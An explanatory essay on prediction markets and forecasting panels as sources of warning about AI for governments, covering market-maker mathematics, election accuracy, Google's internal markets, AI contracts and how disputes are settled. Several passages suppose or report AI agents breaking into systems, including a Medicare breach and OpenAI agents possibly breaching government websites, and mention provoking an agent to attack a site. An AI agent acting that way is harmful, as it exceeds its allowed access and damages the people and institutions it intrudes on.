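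Other traders can see the heavy buying. Some will guess that the buyer knows something, withdraw their offers to sell and raise their own bids. If they push the price above 80 cents, the employee will sell to them. The price therefore moves towards the belief of whoever is confident and rich enough to keep trading, which may be far from the average belief among traders.

Economists call this the marginal-trader hypothesis. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) tested it with records from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, for the last month of the 2024 presidential campaign. Kalshi's election traders were 86 per cent male and half were under 30. People who traded only once put 73 per cent of their money on Kamala Harris and earned the lowest returns. People who made more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79 per cent of the volume, mostly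 backed Donald Trump and earned the highest returns.

Trump's victory made his backers look skilful, so a better test of the hypothesis is whether traders were betting on the candidate they wanted to win. Casual traders from Republican areas were more likely to back Republicans, but Crane and Strumpf found no such link among people with more than 100 trades, who accounted for 93 per cent of the volume.

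### When the price differs from the probability

A trader who dislikes risk will stop buying before the price reaches her own estimate. Under the Kelly criterion, a common rule for sizing bets, she stakes this share of her savings:

(her probability − the price) / (1 − the price)

If a trader believes an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening, she stakes half her savings at a price of 60 cents, a fifth at 75 cents and about a twentieth at 79 cents. Few people will bet much money to correct a price that is only a few cents off.

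Some people trade to protect themselves against a loss. Suppose a company depends on the developer's models and would lose customers after a confirmed break-in, so that an extra dollar would be worth 1.5 times as much to it in that case. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, give a formula that weights each outcome's probability by the value of an extra dollar in that outcome. If the company thinks the chance of a confirmed break-in is 30 per cent, the most it would pay for a contract is

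(0.3 × 1.5) / (0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.39

With many such buyers, the price would overstate the danger.

The price also depends on how much money each trader commits. In a simple model that Crane and Strumpf use, the price is the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by these amounts. If one trader commits $9,000 and puts the probability at 20 per cent, and another commits $1,000 and puts it at 80 per cent, the price is 26 cents. During the 2024 campaign, a single trader reportedly bet more than $30 million on Trump at Polymarket, a large exchange that runs on cryptocurrency. In the last month of the campaign, Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 2.4 percentage points higher than Kalshi's, though Crane and Strumpf do not estimate how much of this gap the trader caused.

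*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* warns that amateur traders who copy one another can pull a price away from the value of the contract. *How good are election prediction markets?* raises the worry that bettors merely follow the news, in which case a reader who also follows the news learns little from the price. Manipulation can also distort prices, as can the cost of tying up money for years in a long contract.

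Checking a market's calibration can reveal such errors. In a well-calibrated market, about 62 per cent of the contracts that trade at 62 cents pay out. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) examined 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts, mainly on Kalshi, and concluded that calibration depends on the contract's subject, the time left until it resolves and the amount traded. A government should therefore check how well calibrated similar contracts have been before it treats a price of 62 cents as a 62 per cent probability.

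### Paying for information in a thin market

The order-book example assumed that somebody was willing to sell to the employee, which may be unrealistic. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, considers a case in which one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they themselves know nothing about it. Nobody will bet against the informed person, so an ordinary market cannot obtain her information. A contract on an unreleased AI model could easily have this problem, because outsiders know that the developer's staff are better informed.

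Even when several people have private information, they have reason to be wary of trading with one another. One trader's gain is another's loss, so an offer to bet is a sign that the other person may know more. Thin markets also tend to stay thin, since traders avoid a market where they may not find anyone to trade with later.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed that a sponsor pay for an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell. It can accept a trade from one person even if nobody else is interested. The version most people use is his logarithmic market scoring rule. It relies on a cost function:

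C(q) = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

Here n is the number of possible outcomes, and qᵢ is the number of contracts that traders hold on outcome i. The sponsor chooses b, which controls how slowly the price moves. A trader who changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of a contract on outcome i at any moment is

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

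The prices always add up to $1, as probabilities should.

Suppose a government sponsors the break-in contract with b = $1,000. There are two outcomes, confirmed and not confirmed, and nobody holds any contracts yet, so each has a price of 50 cents. The employee, who believes 80 per cent, trades as follows:

1. To raise the price of "confirmed" to 80 cents, she must make e^(q₁/b) four times as large as e^(q₂/b), which is still 1. That takes 1,000 × ln 4, or about 1,386 contracts.
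2. Her purchase raises the cost function from 1,000 × ln 2 (about $693) to 1,000 × ln 5 (about $1,609). She pays the difference, $916, or an average of 66 cents per contract.
3. If the break-in is confirmed, she collects $1,386 and makes $470. Otherwise she loses her $916.
4. Her expected profit is 0.8 × $470 − 0.2 × $916, or about $193.

If she cares only about her expected profit, she should stop buying at 80 cents, because the next contract would cost more than she thinks it is worth. The price then matches her estimate of the probability, even though she was the only person who traded.

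*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes the same mechanism as a chain of forecasts, in which each trader replaces the previous forecast and takes over the sponsor's obligation to pay for it. Suppose a second trader raises the price from 80 to 90 cents. If the break-in is confirmed, he gains $118, and the sponsor pays the two traders $588 in total, the same amount it would have paid one person who moved the price directly from 50 to 90 cents. A thousand trades therefore cost the sponsor no more than a single trade with the same starting and ending prices.

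If all outcomes start equally likely, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln n, which is $693 in this example. The sponsor loses this much if traders become certain of the outcome and are right. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) points out that the limit holds however well informed the traders are. A government can therefore fix its budget in advance.

Chen and Pennock describe the market maker's loss as the cost of gathering information. If the employee is right that the chance is 80 per cent, the government pays her $193 on average for replacing a guess of 50 per cent with a better estimate. It pays nothing if nobody changes the price, and it collects money from people who move the price in the wrong direction. A consultant, by contrast, charges the same fee whether the forecast is good or bad.

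Whether $193 is enough depends on what the trader has to do to earn it. An employee who has already read the log might accept it if she could do so legally and safely, but a security researcher who would need two weeks to investigate would not. With b = $50,000, a trader who moved the price from 50 to 80 cents, and was right that the probability was 80 percent, would expect a profit of about $9,600, and the government could lose up to about $34,700. But the trader would have to put up almost $46,000, which many well-informed people do not have.

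Hanson also advises the sponsor to set the starting price at its own estimate of the probability. Suppose the government already thinks the chance is 30 per cent. If traders eventually learn the truth, starting there reduces its expected loss from $693 to $611, but it would lose $1,204 if the unlikely outcome happened. Chen and Pennock add that no market maker with a fixed maximum loss can be deeper than another at every price. Hanson's rule is relatively deep near 50 per cent, while one alternative is deeper near 0 and 100 per cent and may suit contracts on rare events better.

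Hanson's rule also helps a sponsor with several related questions. Suppose a government wants to know whether each of three developers will have a confirmed break-in. If it ran three separate markets, each with b = $1,000, it could lose up to $2,079 in total. A single market on all eight possible combinations, with the same b, has the same maximum loss and could also show whether traders expect the break-ins to happen together. However, such a market becomes harder to compute as questions are added, because each one doubles the number of combinations.

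Exchanges with order books can use subsidies too. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* describes how a sponsor can pay Polymarket traders who post offers close to the current price. According to the article, nobody has a good idea how large a subsidy must be to produce an informative price.

### Forecasting tournaments

A government can instead ask people for their probabilities directly and score them afterwards. Weather forecasters have worked this way for decades. The usual score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is

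Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives the break-in an 80 per cent chance, she scores 0.04 if it is confirmed and 0.64 if it is not. Someone who says 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

Because the error is squared, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes 80 per cent and reports it, she expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, where lower is better. If she reports 100 per cent, she expects 0.20, and if she reports 50, she expects 0.25. Organisers can undermine this incentive by giving a prize only to the winner, because an extreme forecast then offers a better chance of finishing first.

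The organisers must then combine the forecasts. Suppose five people give 20, 30, 30, 40 and 80 per cent. The mean is 40 per cent, while the median is 30 per cent because it doesn't depend on how far the highest forecast is from the rest. Organisers can also give more weight to recent forecasts and to people whose past forecasts were accurate.

The organisers cannot easily tell how much evidence the forecasts contain in total. Suppose two people both start from 50 per cent and both arrive at 70. If they have read the same leaked document, the combined forecast should be 70. If each has found an independent piece of evidence, the two pieces together justify about 84 per cent. In either case, the organisers see only two forecasts of 70 per cent. Many therefore "extremise" the average, moving it away from 50 per cent by an amount that worked well on past questions. In a market, traders can make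 this correction themselves, and they lose money if they overdo it.

### How accurate markets and tournaments have been

Elections provide most of the evidence on real-money markets. Hanson reports that the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, came closer than major polls to the results of US presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons. This comparison favors the markets, because a poll measures current support and does not try to predict how it will change. The political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien found in 2008 that polls adjusted for this did better than the Iowa prices.

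Polls and market prices also measure different things. Tufts Now (2026) gives the example of a Senate race in Maine in which a poll had the Democrat ahead by 49 per cent to 46, while Polymarket gave the Democrats a 68 per cent chance of winning. A fair comparison requires a statistical model that turns polls into probabilities.

Crane and Strumpf made that comparison for the last month of the 2024 campaign, using daily forecasts. Their average Brier scores were:

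| Forecaster | Presidency | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin (polls) | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| The Economist (polls) | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |
| FiveThirtyEight (polls) | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |

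The markets scored better than the poll-based models in the presidential race, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a single event. Polymarket gave Trump an average of 59.5 per cent, while the poll-based models gave him about 50 per cent. If Harris had won, a constant forecast of 59.5 per cent would have scored about 0.35, much worse than the 0.25 for a constant 50 per cent. The battleground states add little evidence, because Trump won all seven. In the Senate races, which were more varied, Kalshi beat FiveThirtyEight only narrowly.

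The House results suggest that thin markets do worse. Traders put $236,000 into Kalshi's 24 district contracts and $10.1 million into the Senate contracts. Someone who had bet on FiveThirtyEight's forecasts against Kalshi's prices would have made 58 cents per dollar in the House districts and lost 92 cents per dollar in the presidential race. Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that six days of House trading are too few to rule out bad luck. Kalshi supplied the trading data for their study, but they took the rival forecasts from other sources.

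DL News reports on a study less favourable to the big exchanges, in which Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University examined about 2,500 markets and found that Polymarket got only 67 per cent right. Kalshi did somewhat better, and both did worse than PredictIt, which limits each trader to $850 per contract. In Crane and Strumpf's comparison, PredictIt did worse than the other markets. Crane and Strumpf's ranking is more informative for the race they studied because they scored the exchanges on that same race over the same days, whereas the percentage of markets an exchange gets right depends heavily on how many easy questions it lists.

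Claims that favour the exchanges call for the same caution. After the November 2026 midterm elections, an unnamed source told Reuters that Polymarket's election forecasts were about 98 per cent accurate, according to *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). An exchange can reach such a figure by listing many safe seats. Traders expected the Democrats to win overall, but they gave the Republican candidate a 70 per cent chance of winning the South Carolina Senate race, which she lost.

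Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis that found markets did no better than poll-based forecasts for most of the midterm campaign and overtook them only as election day approached. In *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, Morris (2026) stresses that his own poll-based model beat the markets when campaigns were still deciding where to spend money. He sells those forecasts, but his point about timing is sound. A government also needs most of its warning early, while it can still change its plans.

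A single upset is weak evidence about a market's accuracy. In August 2026, Kalshi traders gave a candidate named Hong a 95 per cent chance of winning an election in Wisconsin, and she lost. Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara replied that "5% is not 0%", according to Fortune (2026). She was right, since among 20 independent contracts correctly priced at 95 cents, the chance of at least one upset is about 64 per cent. But Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that also lists surprises in Brazil and Serbia. If such upsets happen much more often than the prices imply, her reply does not explain them.

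The best evidence on tournaments comes from a contest that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. University teams competed to predict geopolitical events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. By its leaders' account, its pooled forecasts beat an official control group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. The project gave extra weight to forecasters with good records, moved the pooled probabilities closer to 0 or 100 per cent, and put its best forecasters together in teams of "superforecasters".

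The project also compared markets with pooled forecasts in an experiment that Pavel Atanasov and colleagues published in 2017. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in a play-money market or to state probabilities, alone or in teams, on the same 261 questions. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. But when the researchers weighted the teams' forecasts by recency and past accuracy and then recalibrated them, the teams beat the market. Their advantage was greatest early in long-running questions.

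This is probably the fairest comparison available, because people were randomly assigned to the methods, but it does not show how a market with large real stakes would have done. Dan Schwarz, who built one of Google's internal markets, analysed thousands of contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket for Asterisk (2026). Among contracts that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate, but he found no significant link among shorter ones. Too few questions overlapped for him to compare the exchanges with forecasting sites such as Metaculus, where people state probabilities without betting. He concluded that the exchanges had not been shown to be more accurate than older methods.

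Schwarz also describes how badly a neglected market can fail. Kalshi's weekly contracts on COVID-19 cases and vaccination attracted an average of $8,000 each. One gave a 3 per cent chance that Germany's cases would pass a certain level. A week later, the Omicron variant arrived and cases passed that level.

### Google's two internal markets

A company or government can also run a market for its own staff, who may know things that outsiders do not. Hewlett-Packard tried this in the 1990s. Its markets predicted printer sales better than the official forecasts in 6 of 8 cases, even though, according to Hanson, the official forecasters saw the market prices first.

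Google has run the two largest corporate prediction markets, both described by Schwarz in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*. Bo Cowgill, then an employee and now an economist, started the first, Prophit, with several engineers in April 2005. Employees bet play money and competed for $10,000 in prizes each quarter. About a fifth of the staff placed bets over the next three years. The markets covered more than 60 per cent of Google's quarterly objectives, and a third of the questions were just for fun.

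Prophit's prices were well calibrated and improved over time, although employees were too optimistic about Google. People who sat within a few feet of each other tended to make similar bets. The market influenced at least one decision. Google had failed for six quarters to fill a senior post, and bettors thought it very unlikely to do so on time. After seeing the price, executives made what Schwarz calls "some hard decisions" and completed the hire.

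Prophit ended because its founders wanted to turn it into a public product and could not do so legally. Online gambling was mostly illegal, and the rules differed from state to state. Google hoped that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator, would take over regulation of prediction markets and allow them. Yahoo and Microsoft joined Google's proposal, and Cowgill went to Washington to argue for it in March 2010. But after the financial crisis, politicians were reluctant to loosen financial rules. Google stopped providing engineers for the public launch, the founders moved on, and the last markets paid out in mid-2011. Cowgill later regretted that they had treated the internal market as a step toward a public one instead of a product in its own right.

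Schwarz wanted to avoid that mistake. He first tried a market at Waymo, Google's self-driving car affiliate, to forecast safety figures. A vice-president objected that it would help divisions share information that his own division wanted to restrict. Schwarz returned to Google and launched its second market, Gleangen, in April 2020. By late 2022 about 15,000 people had bet on it, ten times as many as on Prophit, though they made up only 8 per cent of a much larger workforce.

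Managers were still slow to use the forecasts. The teams that planned purchases for Google's data centres mostly accepted that Gleangen would make their forecasts more accurate. But hundreds of people relied on the existing process, partly to decide which businesses got scarce resources, and the managers cared more about keeping it transparent and easy to adjust than about making it more accurate. They had little to gain from better forecasts and could be blamed for any disruption.

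In 2022 Gleangen held a contest on large language models, with questions about Google's own progress, such as how many parameters its next model would have. Six months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which surprised Google's executives far more than the employees who worked with such models. Schwarz realised that he had asked the wrong questions, because the executives needed forecasts about OpenAI and Microsoft. Those forecasts would also have been easier to ask for, since no manager at Google would have had to expose a struggling project.

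## Existing markets and forecasting panels on AI

By late 2026, people were betting millions of dollars a month on AI, mostly on which company's model would top a popularity ranking. Few contracts concern the risks that worry governments, and those few attract little money. Expert panels ask more useful questions, but forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how quickly models would improve on tests.

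### What people bet on

In early 2025 Polymarket had about 25 markets on AI, nearly all thinly traded. By early 2026 it had about 345. In August its Technology category, which also covers science and large technology companies, contained 581, according to Polymarket. These counts overstate the number of distinct questions because the exchange treats each possible answer as a separate market. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of June* lists 19 markets for one question, about which company would have the best AI model at the end of June 2026.

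Polymarket and Kalshi run monthly markets on which company has the best AI model. Both settle them using the ranking on Arena, a website where users compare models' answers and vote for the better one. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) lists monthly trading volumes from August 2025 to October 2026, which add up to about $202 million on Polymarket and $12 million on Kalshi. Polymarket's monthly volume peaked at $36 million in December 2025 and had fallen to $4 million by October 2026.

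Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026) reports that trading on Kalshi and Polymarket totaled $53 billion in July 2026. Even at its most popular, the best-model question drew only about $1 in every 5,300 of that. Sports made up roughly four-fifths of trading in June and July, when the football World Cup was on.

Polymarket traders bet on which company will lead the ranking, while Kalshi traders bet on which named model will. Kalshi lists only some of the models that might win, and in July, September and October 2026 none of the listed models won, so every "yes" contract expired worthless. The exchanges also check the ranking two hours apart, and Polymarket breaks a final tie alphabetically by company name.

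On November 24, Polymarket's price implied a 97 per cent chance that Google would lead Arena's leaderboard at the end of the month. A legislator could conclude from this that Arena's users liked Google's models, but not that those models were the most capable or the most dangerous. Dan Schwarz adds in his Asterisk article that AI experts do not regard Arena as a credible measure. He thinks the existing AI markets are not good enough to help anyone choose a supplier or a regulation.

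People can trade heavily without contributing information. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January* reports $29.0 million of trading on the January 2026 question. About a quarter of it was on whether Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, would lead, which it did not. PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025* shows a similar pattern, as Microsoft attracted more trading than any other company. Much of this trading was probably a way to earn interest. A month before the deadline, someone who buys "no" on a hopeless candidate for 99.5 cents makes about half a per cent with almost no risk, or about 6 per cent a year.

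Other AI contracts cover product launches, share prices, lawsuits and jobs. In late 2025, bets on the release of OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in a week, according to The Information. The table gives a sample of other questions, with volumes from PredictMarketCap, Solflare and a saved copy of Kalshi's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

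| Question | Exchange | Amount traded | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be more tech layoffs in 2026 than in 2025? | Kalshi | $7.5 million | March 2026 |
| Will the AI industry suffer a downturn by the end of 2026? | Polymarket | $1.8 million | March 2026 |
| When will OpenAI achieve AGI? | Kalshi | $507,000 | January 2026 |
| Will Tesla's Optimus robot go on sale before 2027? | Kalshi | $249,000 | March 2026 |
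| Will the New York Times win its lawsuit against OpenAI? | Kalshi | $40,000 | January 2026 |
| Will a major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027? | Kalshi | $27,000 | February 2026 |

The Information describes bets on AGI as bets on whether OpenAI will announce that it has developed AGI. A company may have commercial or legal reasons to make that announcement early, late or never. In late 2025, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance of an announcement in 2026 at 11 to 15 per cent.

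Estimates of the total amount bet on AI vary widely. Schwarz counted $25 million bet on which lab would lead, in data through early March 2026, whereas DeFi Rate's total for Polymarket alone had passed $100 million by the end of February. Schwarz excluded many categories of contract, which may explain some of the difference. His criticism of the questions holds whichever total is right.

### The few questions about risk

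The last contract in the table bears most directly on risk. Under Kalshi's official terms, it pays if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind pauses the development or training of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. People traded $27,258 on it in roughly its first 14 months, less than a thousandth of the amount traded on January's best-model question.

The contract's wording is also very broad. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. On a plain reading, that pause was enough for the contract to pay. A company that stopped all its training for a year would have triggered the same payment, although that would mean something very different to a government. Before August, a price of 13 per cent could therefore have meant a 13 per cent chance of a major halt or of a brief, partial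 one.

The forecasting site Metaculus asked a narrower question: whether a company would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size. *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* records that traders on a copy of the question at Manifold, which uses play money, put the chance at 12 per cent in May 2025. OpenAI's partial pause would probably not have met this definition even if it had come in time. The two questions covered different events and periods, so their similar prices do not show that traders agreed.

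Kalshi also bars trading by the people most likely to know about a coming pause. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* reproduces rules that exclude the companies' employees and anyone else with important non-public information. The price can therefore reflect little more than what outsiders infer from the news.

Exchanges list few risk questions partly because of how they choose them. *Prediction Laundering* (Rohanifar, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) explains that users can suggest questions to Polymarket, but its staff decide which to list, considering news value, likely demand and how easily they can settle the outcome. A question about a developer's internal safeguards would do badly on all three criteria. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Scott Alexander considers whether Polymarket and Kalshi lack the right questions.

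Manifold lets anyone write a question, and Metaculus does not need to attract bets, so both can cover subjects that would be unprofitable for an exchange. For example, Metaculus runs a tournament on AI and jobs in which people forecast employment and wages in particular occupations. It offers $30,000 in prizes for accuracy and $5,000 for useful comments. Metaculus also pays a team of professional forecasters, drawn from the top 0.2 per cent of its users, to publish their predictions and reasoning.

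### Expert panels

A panel's organisers can ask about anything they think matters, whether or not it would interest bettors. The most ambitious panel on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock. It began in 2025 and should last three years. Its members include more than 300 computer scientists, economists, AI industry employees and policy specialists. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and a sample of the public to see whether expertise makes a difference.

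Panel members answer a new set of questions roughly every month. They give a probability for each yes-or-no event. For a quantity, such as a test score or a share of working hours, they give low, middle and high estimates to show how uncertain they are. They also explain their reasoning in writing. Because the panel continues for years, the institute can track how the same people change their minds and eventually score their earlier answers.

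The first results came out in November 2025. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of working hours in the United States by 2030, up from about 4 per cent in late 2024. The experts also gave a 23 per cent chance that by 2030 the world would look most like a "rapid progress" scenario, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in weeks. Finance and labour ministries can use these forecasts, and no exchange had a comparable contract.

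In the spring of 2026 the institute asked about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Assuming this happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The question relies on the panel's future judgement because no existing test measures ability this broad.

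One-off surveys have given similar dates, but small changes in wording can shift the answers by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. The same respondents gave a median date of 2116 for the full automation of labour. Machines that outperform people at every task could presumably automate all labour fairly soon, even allowing for slow adoption, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had not thought the two questions through together.

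### How forecasts about AI have turned out

Forecasts of test scores have often been much too low. The LEAP experts' median forecast for the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, was 14 per cent, but the actual best score was 33 per cent. By May, models could complete tasks nearly as long as forecasters had expected for the end of 2026. That month, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos to its chart with a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

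Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in earlier contests. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Forecasters expected a best score of about 13 per cent by June 2022, but the actual score was about 50 per cent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

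The institute itself has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. This is probably right for tests, but the misses are weaker evidence than their number implies. Suppose a forecaster assumes that models' abilities double every seven months, when they actually double every four. She expects abilities to be 3.3 times as great after a year, but they are 8 times as great. Her forecasts for programming, mathematics and task length will all be too low because of the same mistake about speed.

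A median forecast also leaves out how confident the forecasters were. If an expert's middle estimate was 14 per cent but she thought there was a one in five chance of a score above 30, a result of 33 should not embarrass her much. If she gave that only one chance in a hundred, it should. Forecasters' full ranges therefore matter more than the size of the miss, and a proper check of calibration needs many settled questions. Sarma and colleagues regard the lack of such questions as one of the field's main weaknesses. (Their own report needs some care too, since language models drafted most of it and people checked it.)

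A faster rise in test scores also doesn't mean that everything else the panel forecast will happen sooner. Companies can train models to do well on a particular kind of test, and employers may be slow to change how they work. An expert could forecast programming scores that are much too low and still be right about working hours in 2030.

Metaculus forecasts for general AI have changed substantially, but no one has been able to score them. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait had fallen from 50 years to five as of 2025. In July 2026, the site's forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The second date is somewhat later than 2030, the year implied by the five-year wait, even though models had improved a great deal since 2025.

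The questions' detailed conditions may be part of the explanation. The easier question requires a single system to pass a kind of Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder one also requires a robot to assemble a model car. A system could transform office work without meeting these conditions, and developers have little reason to enter a model for an outdated contest. A government that wants to know when AI will affect its tax revenue or its computer networks should ask about those things directly.

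### Two proposals to pay for better markets

In 2025 an active Polymarket trader proposed paying for more trading in AI contracts. Polymarket was then spending an average of $17,000 a day on rewards for people who posted competitive offers to buy and sell. It gave as much as $5,000 a day to some markets but only $5 to a contract on whether AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. The trader wanted to raise $55,000, enough to pay $30 a day in each of ten AI markets for six months.

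He argued that Polymarket's best traders ignore thin markets, since they may not bother to investigate a doubtful price if they can bet only a few dollars. The rewards would attract more offers and make the research worthwhile. He admitted that he stood to gain from the rewards and offered to stay out of the markets concerned.

The plan was cheap enough to test, but the traders in one market would have shared only about $5,500 over six months. That amount might attract people who already follow AI closely, but it would not pay for weeks of new research, which is what a government would most want to buy.

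*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, a 2026 paper by the economists Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh, proposes that AI developers, large technology companies and philanthropists sponsor contracts on what AI models can do and on employment and wages in individual occupations one, two and five years ahead. A student could check the prices before choosing a degree. A government deciding whether to retrain bookkeepers, which takes years, could see which jobs traders expect to survive.

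Fradkin and his colleagues would rather have the sponsor reward other people for making offers than offer to both buy and sell contracts itself, because a sponsor that trades can end up with losing contracts. They say they cannot do this alone and need a large organisation to take part or pay for research on the contracts. AI developers have the money and good reasons to want the information. But a developer that chose which contracts to sponsor would have little reason to pick one about its own safety failures, so governments or independent donors would have to pay for those.

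### Testing the break-in contract

Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh set four tests for a workable contract. The outcome must be verifiable, its data must stay available and consistent, the result must be hard for traders to influence, and enough people must want to trade. Employment in a large occupation does well on the first three. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes figures for about 830 occupations every year, and no trader can hire or fire enough people to change them much.

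The break-in contract, which pays $1 if an official body confirms a break-in by an AI agent, is partly verifiable. Anyone can check whether a regulator has issued a statement, but the contract would have to define a break-in and list which bodies count. A strict contract could require a finding from a cybersecurity agency, so the Australian prime minister's announcement of the Medicare breach might not satisfy it. A longer list of acceptable sources would cover more real break-ins but also lead to more disputes about what each source had said.

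The contract fails the test of stable data. Fradkin and his colleagues specifically reject outcomes that depend on one company's voluntary disclosure, and governments learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI chose to send an email. California's annual summary of critical safety incidents, due from 2027, would be a more regular source. A contract on the number of incidents in that summary would be easier to settle but much less relevant, because most break-ins fall outside California's definition.

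It is also fairly easy to game. A company could delay its notice until after the deadline, even if it had no stake in the contract. A trader who had bet on "yes" could try to provoke an agent into attacking a poorly protected website and then report the attack. The temptation grows with the money in the market, so a sponsor that attracted more trading would make this problem worse.

Public interest in such a contract would probably rise and fall with news coverage. Many people would have traded it in the week after the Australian announcement, when coverage peaked. In the months before the announcement, when the breach had already happened and a warning would have been most valuable, the contract might have attracted as little money as Kalshi's contract on safety pauses.

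A better version would name several official sources, cover a full year and pay according to the number of confirmed break-ins, so any one announcement would matter less. The main difficulty would remain. The contracts that best pass the tests use figures governments already publish, while companies keep private the facts governments lack.

### Who decides what happened

Somebody has to rule on every contract. On Kalshi an Outcome Review Committee does this, and on PredictIt the operator decides, according to *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026). Metaculus leaves the decision to its staff, and Manifold usually leaves it to whoever wrote the question. Polymarket uses an outside system called UMA, which works roughly as follows:

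1. Somebody proposes an outcome and puts up a deposit. One of the people interviewed by Rohanifar and colleagues gave the amount as $750.
2. Others have two hours to challenge the proposal by putting up a deposit of their own. If nobody does, the outcome stands.
3. If the dispute continues, people who hold UMA's digital tokens vote on the answer. Someone with more tokens has more votes.
4. Voters who side with the majority earn a reward, and those who do not lose a small part of their holding.

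The reward encourages people to take voting seriously, but it also gives them a reason to guess how others will vote instead of working out what happened. Token holders may also have bet on the outcome. Someone with a million break-in contracts would receive $1 million from a "yes" ruling, and could vote for it with tokens he already owned.

*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on how prediction markets settle, cites two Polymarket disputes from 2025. In March, token holders ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two countries had not yet signed one. A single holder cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket called this "unprecedented" but did not refund the losers. The July dispute was over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit. Token holders decided that he had not, although many news outlets had described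 his outfit as one.

A committee can also reach a disputed answer. In February 2026, according to Fortune, Polymarket paid out on a bet that the rapper Cardi B would perform at the Super Bowl, while Kalshi called her brief appearance ambiguous. Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* attributes the dispute to the wording, because both sides agreed on what she had done on stage but not on whether it was a performance. Two exchanges could easily disagree in the same way over a break-in contract, for example about whether OpenAI's agents breached the US government websites they interacted with.

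Rohanifar and colleagues argue that the final number hides such judgements, a process they call "prediction laundering". Staff first decide which questions people can bet on. The price then combines sincere forecasts with hedges and with large bets by a few rich traders. After a dispute, the site shows only "yes" or "no". One interviewee said she knew a figure of 72 per cent came from "a mess of guesses and incentives", but that it still felt like the truth.

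The study involved only 27 people, many of them new to cryptocurrency, so it cannot show how often prices mislead readers or how wrong they are. It also describes Polymarket as using automated market makers, although the exchange switched to an order book in 2022. "Laundering" is a harsh word for something that also happens in polls and official statistics, since an unemployment rate depends on someone deciding who counts as unemployed.

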